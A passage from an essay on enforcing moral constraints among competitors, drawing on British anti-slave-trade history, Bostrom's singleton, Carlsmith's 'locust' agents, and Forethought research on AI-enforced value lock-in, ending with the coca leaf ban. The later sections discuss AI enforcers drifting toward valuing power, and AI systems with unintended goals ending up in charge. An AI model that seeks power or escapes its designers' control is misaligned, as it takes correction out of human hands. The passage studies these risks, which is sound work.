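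British diplomats therefore asked for treaties with a right of mutual search, which let each country's warships stop the other's merchant ships. Mixed courts, with officials from both countries, would try the captured ships and crews. Britain also wanted these courts to be able to condemn a ship that was obviously equipped to carry slaves, even if it had none on board.

But a slaver could raise the flag of a country that hadn't agreed to searches, often the United States. Britain had fewer than ten ships on patrol off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. At the peak, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), patrols against the trade occupied more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. From 1811 to 1850 alone, slavers carried about 14 times as many people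 across the Atlantic, or about 525,000 per decade.

Britain turned to force against weaker countries to suppress the slave trade. In 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's permission, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Parliament authorized the same searches of Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors, burned slave ships and coastal depots, and sent men inland after the slavers. Brazil passed a law against the trade that year and began to enforce it. Because Brazil was the largest remaining market, its enforcement reduced the trade much more than the patrols at sea did.

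Britain was more careful with strong countries. It suspended its search agreement with France in 1845 because the searches had angered the French so much. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but gave way when the United States objected. It backed down again in 1858, when its searches in Cuban waters raised fears that the United States would seize Cuba. The United States did not agree to mutual search until 1862, during the American Civil War. The Atlantic slave trade ended after Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

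Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest. So the trade ended without a singleton, but ending it took sixty years, partly because slavers could evade Britain by flying the flag of any country whose ships it didn't dare to search.

### What the campaign cost Britain

About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape also estimate Britain's average yearly losses from 1808 to 1867.

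| Source of loss | Percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Business from trading slaves and supplying slavers | 0.55 |
| Lower sales to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower sales to Britain's West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24 |
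| Total given by Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78 |

(The items actually add up to 1.95. The difference equals the lost sales to West Africa, which may overlap with the lost business of supplying slavers.)

On these figures, policing the slave trade accounted for about 3 percent of the total. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up while others kept trading and using slaves. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850. The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows how much of this business Britain would otherwise have kept.

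Even so, Britain remained the strongest naval power throughout. A country that loses 2 percent of its income every year can still grow at the same rate, earning 98 whenever it would have earned 100. The percentage gap widens only if the country also invests less or loses an industry that would have grown faster than the rest. A rich enforcer can bear a constant handicap for generations. Bostrom's argument concerns a handicap that compounds, and Britain's apparently didn't compound enough in sixty years to threaten its position.

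### Why Britain paid

Britain could have stopped trading slaves itself and ignored what others did. Kaufmann and Pape reject the obvious explanation for its campaign, that it wanted to impose the same handicap on its competitors. By the late 1830s, when British pressure became heavy, cutting off slaves to Cuba and Brazil would mainly have made sugar more expensive for British consumers. Almost the only people who stood to gain were West Indian planters, who no longer had any political influence.

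The movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshiped outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the official church, and they feared that God would punish the whole country for it. Their fear resembles the believer's argument for banning sabbath trading, but the case for enforcement didn't depend on belief in divine punishment, because slavery had victims that anyone could see.

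Dissenters never came close to a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 percent of voters, enough to decide close elections. Politicians who cared less about slavery accepted the abolitionists' program to stay in power, an arrangement Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll." In 1841 the government proposed to end the extra duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Abolitionists objected, 33 members of the governing party deserted it, and the government fell.

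Parliament equalized the duties anyway in 1846. British people bought more slave-grown sugar, which helped pay for the slave trade that their navy was trying to stop. Demand for slaves rose in Cuba and Brazil, and by the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, almost as many as at the peak of the trade in the 1780s.

Kaufmann and Pape suspect that people are almost never willing to give up so much just to help foreigners. They find only one clear case of moral action on this scale, and it depended on religious fears about Britain itself and on lucky election results. So a coalition hoping for a powerful enforcer with good motives may wait a long time.

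### The contest to become the enforcer

Britain already had the strongest navy when it began enforcing. Where nobody is clearly dominant, several agents may fight for the position, each afraid of living under another's rules. Scruples are a handicap in that fight too, because an agent that won't kill innocent people may lose to one that will, and the winner then decides what to enforce. Scrupulous agents could back a more ruthless one, but they would have to trust it to keep their constraint after it no longer needed them.

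Bostrom admits that creating a singleton by force could be dangerous and cause serious losses if its opponents are powerful, but he replies that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too. His 2004 paper imagines a war for resources among shifting alliances, which ends when one alliance wins and its members bind themselves to it permanently. That alliance would be a kind of singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one directly and avoid most of the fighting. A singleton formed in advance might also share its benefits more fairly than whoever first acquired a decisive technology would.

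These are good reasons to prefer agreement to conquest, but they don't help much if rivals refuse to agree, which is why the coalition wanted a dominant enforcer.

### An enforcer above its own rule

A dominant enforcer may exempt itself from the rule or use its powers for other purposes. Britain's search treaties were mutual, but its navy did nearly all the policing. French and American critics suspected that Britain's real aim was to control sea trade. In 1845 William Hutt asked the House of Commons how Britons would feel if American or Russian ships had chased, burned or sunk British smugglers. He was asking for the reciprocity that Kant required, which Britain was not offering Brazil.

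Kaufmann and Pape find little evidence for the critics' suspicion. Britain's West African naval bases were thousands of miles from its valuable trade routes and had almost no use except against slavers. But they note that the bases may have become useful in the 1880s, when European powers were dividing up Africa. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) argues that the campaign led to a new idea of intervention and made abolition a guiding norm for "civilisational" action abroad. People can sincerely build up power for a moral purpose and leave it to successors with other purposes. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the same history that liberals should use force sparingly, though the alternatives aren't easy either.

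### A bad enforcer with no rivals

When one country adopts ruinous policies, its people can sometimes leave, other countries may overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to places where life is better. Bostrom acknowledges that none of these remedies would work against a bad singleton. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would find "Avoid all change" an easy rule to apply. Assadi also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's worry that even a well-meaning world government might slowly decay without competition.

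Bostrom replies that a singleton needn't resemble a huge bureaucracy or a tyranny. Its inhabitants could elect it, and it might enforce only a few basic laws. It could also preserve many different societies, so that people could still compare them and learn from their mistakes. But these safeguards are least likely to survive under a bad singleton, which would have strong reasons to abolish them. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton could increase the risk of permanent global oppression, and he treats what anyone should do about it now as a separate question.

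Several strong enforcers can restrain one another, but they can also obstruct enforcement. The United States limited Britain's power over the seas by refusing to let it search ships flying the American flag, which also let slavers sail under that flag for decades.

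## Competitors that cannot be deterred or reached

Britain could push Brazil into suppressing the slave trade because British warships could reach Brazil's harbors and its government presumably had more to lose than slave imports. But other competitors may want to break the rule more than they want anything else, or they may live too far away for anyone to stop them in time.

### What a threat needs

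The philosopher David Lewis writes in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that a defender may need a real intention to retaliate in order to deter someone. But even a sincere threat fails if its target doesn't mind the retaliation.

The lying dealers weighed the expected penalty against the gain from a lie, but how much either matters depends on the violator's values. A heavy fine won't deter someone who doesn't care about money. Threats also fail against an agent that expects to lose everything it values whether or not it obeys.

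*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes agents in nearly this position, settlers racing outward from Earth a million years from now. Those who fall behind would trade a medium speed for a gamble on going either much faster or much slower, because they care only about getting back to the front. Suppose such a settler has a 1 percent chance of catching up if it obeys a rule and a 3 percent chance if it breaks the rule. It will break the rule even if the coalition destroys it whenever the gamble fails, because being left behind is as bad for the settler as being destroyed.

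Some competitors couldn't be deterred because they couldn't understand a threat. A virus can't be deterred, for example, and Carlsmith accepts that something fairly unintelligent might spread through space in a similar way. He worries more about competitors backed by a superintelligence.

Violators who can be deterred may also pretend that threats don't affect them. Kavka mentions Schelling's observation that being irrational, or having fewer options, can help someone deter others. The same traits can help the target of a threat, because there is little point in threatening a rival who seems unable to change course. A coalition that gives up on deterrence too easily may end up fighting rivals who were bluffing.

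### Why a bargain fails with locusts

Carlsmith's "locust-like" agents want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer also wants resources, but it wants them to make paperclips, which gives others something to bargain with.

Suppose two rivals are settling 100 galaxies. Each can race, burning a fifth of every galaxy it takes in order to reach the next one sooner, or it can go slowly and burn nothing. If both do the same, each takes 50 galaxies. If only one races, it takes 70. The table shows how much each rival has left to use, in units of one whole galaxy.

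| | First rival has left | Second rival has left |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 50 | 50 |
| Only the first races | 56 | 30 |
| Both race | 40 | 40 |

If both rivals want material they can use, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A paperclip maximizer would therefore welcome a treaty it could trust, because each side would avoid burning 10 galaxies' worth of material.

A locust wants to burn that material, so the saving is worth nothing to it. Threatening to race if it races doesn't help either. If others raced too, its share would fall from 70 galaxies to 50, but it would still rather burn those 50 than hold 50 that it has promised not to burn. An arms treaty has the same problem, because Carlsmith's locusts enjoy building weapons. He compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard. He concludes that others must either prevent such agents from arising or keep them from growing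 strong enough to be a problem.

He is right that locusts won't agree to burn less for its own sake, but a threat to their growth might still work. Suppose a locust colony holds one galaxy and is surrounded by a much stronger coalition. If it fights, it has a 5 percent chance of breaking out and consuming 50 galaxies, and otherwise the coalition destroys it. Fighting would therefore gain it 2.5 galaxies on average, so it should accept if the coalition offers to let it consume three in peace.

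This works only if the locust cares about its total growth, not just how fast it grows today, and if the coalition stays strong. If the locust's chance of breaking out rises to 10 percent, fighting is worth five galaxies to the locust, and three are no longer enough. Even if it works, the coalition has to abandon three galaxies, along with anyone who lives there, to the behavior it wanted to stop.

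### How likely are locusts, and how bad?

Carlsmith admits that his example is a little unfair, because he took the thing rivals would agree not to do and imagined an agent that values it for its own sake. Real competition may never produce such an agent. More likely, agents would value growth to different degrees, and those that also valued something else could still lose that other thing. During his talk, Carlsmith came to regret calling these agents "locusts", because the word makes them sound like pests.

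A world full of such competitors might still have some value. They would probably have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outcompete one another, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Carlsmith is less hopeful that such a world would contain pleasure or kindness to the weak. He thinks unlimited competition is likely enough to turn out really bad that nobody should simply let it happen.

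### Deterring, disabling and preventing

Deterrence is the least demanding way to stop violations, because would-be violators restrain themselves. It also works even when enforcement is imperfect, since a coalition that catches only half of all violations can compensate by doubling the penalty.

To disable a violator, a coalition has to take away its ships, factories or weapons. This works on locusts because it doesn't depend on what they want, but the coalition must be able to defeat them no matter how much they are willing to lose. It must also act before they grow too strong. If a locust settlement doubles in strength every ten years and the coalition can defeat one up to a thousand times its original strength, the coalition has about a century to act. The critical share for joint punishment doesn't account for this deadline.

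Preventing anyone from creating violators requires power over people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 settlements, and on average one of them would create locusts each century. A coalition that relies on disabling locusts has to fight about one settlement a century, while one that relies on prevention has to inspect all 1,000 continuously, even though about 999 would have caused no trouble. If prevention stops 99 percent of attempts, one still succeeds every 10,000 years on average, so the coalition also needs enough force to defeat those locusts.

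Carlsmith's examples of such control include banning the creation of locust-like agents and limiting reproduction, technological progress, space settlement and military power. These limits remind him of the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Some people might want similar controls for other reasons, such as stopping sadists from creating victims.

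A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, nobody could safely leave that group alone anywhere, and nobody could punish the group afterwards.

Even a civilization with total control at home couldn't stop aliens from becoming locusts. Carlsmith accepts that a civilization that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to fully grown alien power maximizers or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them. He guesses that life is so rare that none are within reach.

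### Colonies too far away to police

Nothing travels faster than light, so if a colony 1,000 light-years away breaks a rule, the center learns of it at least 1,000 years later. A fleet then needs at least another 1,000 years to get there. If the colony doubles its strength every century, it will be about a million times stronger when the fleet arrives than when it broke the rule. A government that sent the fleet on the basis of the first report would not know how strong an opponent the fleet would face.

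Hanson thinks central control could work at first. As long as the region around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after early colonists who deviate. But he expects growth and innovation there to slow eventually. Once enough colonists with different values are far away and moving fast, neither threats nor rewards from the center can control them. The frontier then selects for the colonists who expand fastest, who spend little on luxuries and don't care what they leave behind.

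Even a small handicap matters in such a race. When the leaders have crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy, a colonist who travels 1 percent slower is 1,000 light-years behind, and others have already taken the best places ahead.

Hanson's picture depends on many assumptions, and he gives it at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. The picture leaves some room for other values, because colonists could stay near the front for a long time even if they sometimes left behind a few settlers, who could develop the region in their own way. This would suit agents who want to do something good with a place after the race has moved on, but it would help less if an agent's constraint forbids something the race requires.

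### Bostrom's loyal colonists

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could enforce its basic laws over such distances by sending out only colonists that have a fundamental desire to obey them. One of those laws would require colonists to give the same desire to any offspring they create. Checks on each new colonist would improve with technology until the chance of a defection was close to zero. He regards this as essentially a technical problem.

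But a falling chance of defection isn't necessarily enough, because the number of colonists keeps rising. If generation $t$ has $n_t$ new colonists and each has a chance $\varepsilon_t$ of lacking the desire, the expected number of defectors is

$$\sum_t n_t\,\varepsilon_t.$$

Start with 1,000 colonists and a failure chance of one in a million, and let each generation be twice as large as the one before. If the checks never improve, the expected total passes one in the tenth generation. If the failure chance halves each time, every generation still adds as much risk as the last. If it falls to a quarter each time, the expected total never exceeds 2 in 1,000. (Colonists can't keep doubling forever, because even settling space at the speed of light brings in new resources much more slowly than that, so the checks could eventually improve more slowly too.)

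Hanson assumes that technology will have almost stopped improving by the time he describes, so the checks might stop improving too. The first colonists would also be the farthest away, and they would have left when the checks were weakest. Bostrom answers that a singleton could postpone settling distant space until it had mastered the technology. This works only if nobody else can leave earlier, so the singleton must control every launch before it can rely on its colonists' loyalty.

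Even if colonies copy their values accurately, they may interpret them differently as they learn. Two colonies 10,000 light-years apart might both sincerely want to obey a ban on killing but disagree about whether deleting a copy of a mind counts as killing. If one asked the other, it would wait at least 20,000 years for an answer.

Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" for agents who want to modify their own minds without losing their values. The agent gives someone it trusts, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to reverse a change that the agent wouldn't have approved of beforehand. This could catch a sudden conversion to ruthlessness, but it might miss many small changes if the agent would have approved of each one just before it happened.

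The first defector is dangerous because others may not be able to catch it. Its loyal neighbors outnumber it at first, but wanting to obey the law doesn't by itself mean wanting to enforce it. Hanson's description of a successful central government requires more than obedience. For a million years, all its colonists would have nearly the same personality, and each would work hard to stop its neighbors, its descendants and its own future self from changing. Such colonists might overwhelm a lone defector if they noticed it early. But a colony that keeps warships ready to police its neighbors has fewer resources for expansion, so the best enforcers would tend to be behind the front, in areas a fast defector had already left.

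### If defense is much easier than attack

A coalition has less to fear from distant violators if they can't take what it already holds. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers a war between two civilizations that each control a whole galaxy and have discovered all useful technology. He concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a well-prepared defender.

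The podcast host Rob Wiblin uses two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart to explain the reasoning. A laser beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker would be aiming at where its target was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. It could hit a star, but not a habitat that keeps changing course at random. A missile could steer toward the habitat, but at 90 percent of the speed of light, the defender would have up to about 250,000 years of warning. A small push from a defensive laser would make the missile miss. Invading ships would have to slow down, and their exhaust would make them easy to see.

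The defender has to spread out in advance into billions of moving habitats, which is somewhat less efficient than collecting energy around fixed stars. A young civilization on one planet would be an easy target. Millidge, who says he isn't a physicist, also makes an exception for attackers who hate the defender for ideological reasons and might fight even though they would lose more than they gained. Locusts could be another exception. Wiblin points out that a paperclip maximizer would end up with fewer paperclips if it invaded, but agents that enjoy burning resources might not object to a wasteful war.

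Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defense would have the advantage. The commenter on his talk puts the chance at perhaps 80 percent, and infers that leaving locusts completely alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. That figure is right only if nothing is lost when defense has the advantage. But locusts could still settle empty galaxies first, and if they got 10 percent of them, the expected loss would be 28 percent. Wiblin himself expects the long-run division of the universe to depend almost entirely on who settles each galaxy first.

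Easy defense also protects violators from enforcers. If nobody can conquer a prepared galaxy, a coalition can keep its own galaxies free of slavery, but it can't free slaves in anyone else's. It would have to stop a violator before the violator had settled and built defenses.

### When enforcers come to want power

A coalition's own enforcers may also become a threat. Carlsmith describes a pressure toward locust-like values that arises when agents start to value useful things, such as power, for their own sake. Enforcers need money, weapons and information. An enforcer who wants these for their own sake will never turn down a larger budget, and may end up with more of them than a colleague who wants them only to stop killings.

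Suppose a coalition gives the most resources to the units that catch the most violators. One percent of its force belongs to units that have come to value power itself, and they grow 1 percent a year faster than the rest. After about 460 years they make up half the force, even if nobody else's values have changed. They may have kept the constraint the whole time, so their record looks excellent. Their different values may show only when few violators are left and the other units want to disband. The units that value power would rather find new enemies or let a few old ones survive.

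The coalition may even have reason to recruit such units. Enforcers normally fall behind members who obey the rule but leave punishment to others. Units that enjoy the power punishing gives them need less persuasion, so they are attractive to a coalition with too few volunteers.

The coalition might weaken this selection by keeping budgets fixed, changing commanders regularly, and promoting people for something other than the number of violators they catch. Bostrom thinks a singleton would have to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution, partly through the taxes and bans it uses on everyone else. He also speculates that future agents might scan one another's minds to verify their commitments. But whoever did the scanning would hold a great deal of power too, and Carlsmith doubts whether anyone could control selection at every level where it happens. Any such checks also add to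 the coalition's handicap, because rivals who don't care whether their successors share their values can spend the same resources on growth.

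## Does universal enforcement become value lock-in?

Enforcers who never want power for its own sake can still do lasting harm if the rule they enforce is mistaken. When one village bans something harmless, people can move away or wait for the elders to die. If a coalition that nobody can escape or defeat bans it everywhere, the ban could last as long as civilization does.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a general form of this danger, global value lock-in, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The definition also covers narrowing that eventually ends, if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a big difference to how good the future is.

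Their definition depends on what powerful actors will probably do, not on what they could do. If every ruler could repeal a cruel law tomorrow but none will ever want to, the values behind the law are locked in. The researchers admit that a drawback of this definition is that it doesn't distinguish founders who rashly fix their first guess from a society that has thought for centuries, is still willing to listen, and no longer expects to change its mind. So lock-in isn't bad by definition, and most people would be glad if no powerful actor ever again wanted to keep slaves.

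Enforcing a side constraint everywhere isn't automatically value lock-in, because a side constraint restricts acts, whereas lock-in concerns what powerful actors care about. The argument that universal enforcement leads to lock-in has four premises.

1. To remove its handicap, a coalition must bind every serious competitor.
2. To keep the handicap from coming back, it must stop new rivals from growing up outside the rule and stop members from leaving.
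3. A power that can do this can also preserve whatever code it holds.
4. The code reflects the moral views of the people who founded the coalition.

If all four are true, a coalition that removes its handicap permanently is also able to make its founders' morality permanent.

### Binding competitors and keeping them bound

A coalition can ignore some violators if the handicap from its constraint hardly compounds, as in Britain's case. But if the constraint slows the coalition's growth, even a tiny rival eventually becomes a serious one, so over long periods the coalition has to bind almost everyone. It only has to bind their conduct, so a competitor that obeys a ban on killing can still want paperclips.

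Keeping everyone bound by the constraints takes more power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that to stay dominant, an institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building an institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle empty parts of space. They think an institution whose loyal AI systems far outnumbered everyone else could carry out the necessary surveillance with few resources.

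In principle, a coalition that only wants to enforce a ban on slavery could leave alone a new power that also refused to keep slaves, since that power wouldn't put the coalition at a disadvantage by using slave labor. But a rival strong enough to defy the coalition might start breaking the rule later, and inspectors can't tell whether it will. A coalition that expects a single violation to be disastrous will therefore be tempted to prevent any rival from emerging, even a law-abiding one. If it does, no outsider will be able to pressure it to change its code.

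### How a code could outlast its founders

Past rulers have usually failed to make their values permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Japan almost completely suppressed guns for a long time, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attribute such failures to foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, technological change, and rebellion. A coalition without rivals would face no foreign intervention. The researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove the other causes too.

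In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AI to enforce a constitution. The power would build an AI that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. The power would design all military and police AIs to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building AIs that don't, and to consult the constitutional AI in disputes. It would also store copies of the constitutional AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the enforcers hadn't changed as they learned. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

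Keeping the copies accurate is the easy part. If $n$ copies (an odd number) each have an independent chance $p$ of an error at some point, a majority vote among them gets that point wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each copy has a 1 percent chance of error, three copies reduce the risk to about 0.03 percent and five reduce it to about 0.001 percent. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the copies have to be far apart.

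An AI's values are harder to keep fixed while it learns. An AI that has policed the world for a thousand years has met many situations its designers never imagined, and its values may have shifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest briefing several freshly reset copies in different ways and letting them vote. This removes random drift, but it doesn't help if the same argument persuades every copy. An institution that regarded such persuasion as a malfunction could keep its AIs away from the argument. In the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy altogether, since the surest way to preserve a moral code is to stop anyone from seriously questioning it.

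The three researchers are less certain about keeping AI systems faithful than about storing information or holding off rivals, because nobody yet has a reliable way to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its designers intend. They warn that if designers fail at this, AI systems with goals nobody chose could end up in charge, which might also leave people unable to change their minds. They add that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals its founders couldn't later change. A dominant coalition could plausibly preserve its code, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

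### Treaties that the weapons obey

Enforcement could become permanent even without a single ruler. MacAskill suggests that two countries could agree to build all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty. Each country would have to verify the other's systems, which he thinks would be possible in principle if researchers learn to understand AIs from their internal workings.

This would make leaving a treaty much harder. Finland left the landmine ban by giving six months' notice. If its army had consisted of machines that refused to lay mines even when the government ordered it, the notice would have made no difference. Two rivals might both want such a treaty, since it could save them from an arms race or a war, and MacAskill notes that it needn't last forever. But as with other arms inspections, inspectors who examine a rival's military AI closely enough to confirm that it will obey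 the treaty may also learn how to defeat it.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A coalition wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A short hold on power can become a permanent one, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure their power for another 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure it for another 40.

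Longer and longer terms alone won't keep a government in power forever. If each term carries a 10 percent chance of losing power, the government has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten terms, which together last more than 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If it also halves the risk each term, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, it has about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

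The range of things leaders control can also grow. MacAskill mentions a world that commits only to some minimal moral norms, which then lead step by step to a much fuller lock-in. This could easily happen to a coalition that starts with one constraint. Once it has inspectors, courts and fleets to enforce a ban on killing, it can enforce another ban just by giving the same fleet new instructions.

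Good intentions don't remove the temptation to stay in power, because power helps people protect whatever they value. A decent government may think it reckless to risk losing power to fascists one day. But the example assumes that leaders keep wanting power. Members of a coalition who shared only a dislike of killing might well disagree about everything else, and some would resist the next ban.

### What the founders can leave open

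The founders of an institution can only write down the moral views they already hold, but they can include a way to change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its founders would then lock in a procedure and leave most of the results to later generations.

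The American constitution, MacAskill's example of lasting influence, is partly of this kind. He writes that its liberal values have persisted for over 250 years in "modified but recognisable form". The founders' code tolerated slavery, which later Americans abolished through the code's amendment procedure, though only after a civil war. So the premise that the code reflects its founders' morality is true at the start, and how long it stays true depends on whether people can actually use that procedure.

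### A floor or a goal?

The main reply to this argument is that a constraint sets a minimum standard of conduct and leaves goals open. A world that permanently bans killing could still contain monks, gamblers, mathematicians and people who want to fill a galaxy with paperclips, as long as they pursue their goals without killing anyone. The range of values that powerful actors might hold would shrink, but perhaps not by much.

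This reply is weaker when the rule forbids the creation of certain minds. Would-be killers can still argue against a ban on killing, but if a coalition bans the creation of locust-like agents, no such agent will ever exist to object. The ban also directly restricts which values future powerful actors can have.

How restrictive a ban is depends on how many kinds of mind it covers. One member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every value system except that of the locusts. Carlsmith answered that this would help if the danger is that narrow, but that one would first have to check all the other ways bad values might have an advantage. Another listener pointed out that the first dangerous agents will probably be only half-locusts. Someone would then have to decide how locust-like a mind may be, and others could later change that limit. Suppose each generation bans the creation of the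 tenth of the still-permitted kinds of mind that care most about growth. No single step is drastic, but after 20 generations only about 12 percent of the original range is left.

MacAskill adds that even without a dictator, people could entrench their values by designing their successors. Moral progress may depend partly on new people growing up without their elders' convictions. If parents or governments choose the next generation's convictions in advance, that source of change disappears.

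### A nineteenth-century coalition

A floor made of ordinary prohibitions can also forbid far too much. Suppose the governments that suppressed the slave trade had been able to enforce their own criminal laws everywhere and forever. They could have ended slavery much sooner, but until 1861 English law also prescribed death for sex between men. Enforcing that ban would have kept some men from ever living with the person they loved. Its supporters could still have called it a floor that left people's goals open, because it forbade only one kind of act and applied to everyone.

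That ban would fail the tests that earlier supported enforcement, because the act has no unwilling victim and hinders nobody's freedom. The reply about floors is convincing only for rules that protect people from something they haven't accepted. But the founders decide who counts as a victim, and they can be badly wrong, either by counting those who aren't victims or by leaving out those who are.

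This worry also applies to real international bans. In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) studied norms against activities such as piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and the killing of endangered animals. He found that such norms become worldwide bans mainly because governments can't cope alone with crimes that cross borders and because people have moral motives, including compassion, religious belief, prejudice and an urge to convert others.

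Most of the bans developed in a similar way. At first, most societies regarded the activity as legitimate under some conditions, and governments often took part in it. Then legal scholars, religious groups and other campaigners redefined it as an evil and pressed every state to make it a crime. If they succeeded, police around the world began to act against it. Only some bans reached a final stage in which the activity nearly disappeared. Nadelmann observed that the norms behind global bans typically "mirror the criminal laws" of the states that have dominated international society.

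Brown University's summary of his later book with Peter Andreas makes the stronger claim that generations of Western powers exported their own definitions of crime, partly to promote their own morals. This supports the premise about founders, but it doesn't show that the bans are wrong, since the campaign against the slave trade also began with the religious fears of a minority in one country. A better test is whether governments can correct a ban once its original justification has failed.

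### The case of the coca leaf

Indigenous people in the Andes have used coca leaves, which contain cocaine, for thousands of years, and many chew them or drink them as tea. In 1949, at the request of Peru and then Bolivia, the United Nations sent a commission to study the effects of chewing. In its conclusions, printed in the UN's *Methods of Work* (1950), the commission called chewing a habit, not an addiction, and noted that people stopped when they had enough good food. But it said that chewing kept people malnourished, made them less productive and caused "undesirable changes of an intellectual and moral character", though it admitted that people disputed how common those changes were. It recommended suppressing the habit gradually.

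The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 listed the coca leaf alongside cocaine and called for an end to coca chewing within 25 years. In *The UN coca leaf review and Indigenous Peoples' rights*, WOLA, an advocacy group in Washington, blames this on two "deeply biased" rulings by the World Health Organization in 1952 and 1954.

Earlier drug treaties had mostly regulated legal supply, the legal scholar Boister explains in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*. They did not restrict the growing of coca and cannabis because both had traditional uses. The 1961 convention limited the drugs on its lists to medical and scientific purposes. At the conference that adopted it, countries that grew opium, coca or cannabis wanted weak controls on plants and stricter ones on synthetic drugs. Countries that manufactured drugs, such as Britain and Switzerland, opposed restrictions on their own medical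 products. The group that wanted the strictest rules, led by countries including the United States, France and Sweden, had no direct economic interest in the trade, so its members would lose little from the restrictions they wanted others to accept.

*The global drug prohibition regime* attributes prohibition to a series of decisions by a specific group of powerful states. Boister's account suggests that other states also had some influence, because their opposition removed several of the harshest proposals, including a mandatory trade embargo on countries that broke the rules.

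In 2009, Bolivia proposed deleting the convention's ban on chewing coca. According to Drug Law Reform's *Coca leaf and the UN Drugs Conventions*, a coalition led by the United States blocked the amendment. WOLA counts 18 countries that opposed it. Bolivia then left the convention, effective 1 January 2012, and asked to rejoin with a reservation allowing traditional uses of the leaf on its own territory. It promised to keep controlling coca to prevent illegal drug production.

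To stop this, a third of the convention's 183 members, or 61 countries, had to object within a year, according to the UN drugs office's notice *Bolivia to re-accede to UN drug convention*. The United Nations' *Bolivia (Plurinational State of): Accession* (2013) lists only 15 objectors, including the United States, Russia, Britain and Mexico. Bolivia rejoined the convention on 10 February 2013. So a small group could prevent a change for everyone but couldn't stop one country from getting an exemption.

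### A ban with a new reason

At Bolivia's request, the World Health Organization later carried out its first critical review of coca leaf in more than 30 years. WHO (2026) reports that its expert committee found no significant public health risk in traditional chewing or coca tea. The committee still recommended leaving coca in the same legal category, because people can easily and profitably make cocaine from it and the cocaine market is growing fast. Since the committee proposed no change, the UN's drug commission didn't need to vote in March 2026.

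Critics consider this a new excuse to keep an old ban. In *Coca Chronicles*, Jelsma and Walsh call the committee's interpretation of the rules controversial. *Coca review denouement*, published by TNI, a research institute that campaigns for drug reform, argues that the treaty would still have controlled coca growing and cocaine production if the leaf had been taken off the list. It roughly estimates that a trafficker would need 700,000 coca tea bags to extract one kilogram of cocaine, which would cost far more than the drug's wholesale price in Europe.

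The committee's worry about cocaine has some basis, since cocaine harms many people who have no connection to coca chewing. But the justification for the ban in the 1950s was that chewing itself was harmful and addictive, and the ban has survived on a different justification since that one failed. If this can happen without AI enforcers or a world government, a coalition with both might keep a mistaken rule for much longer.

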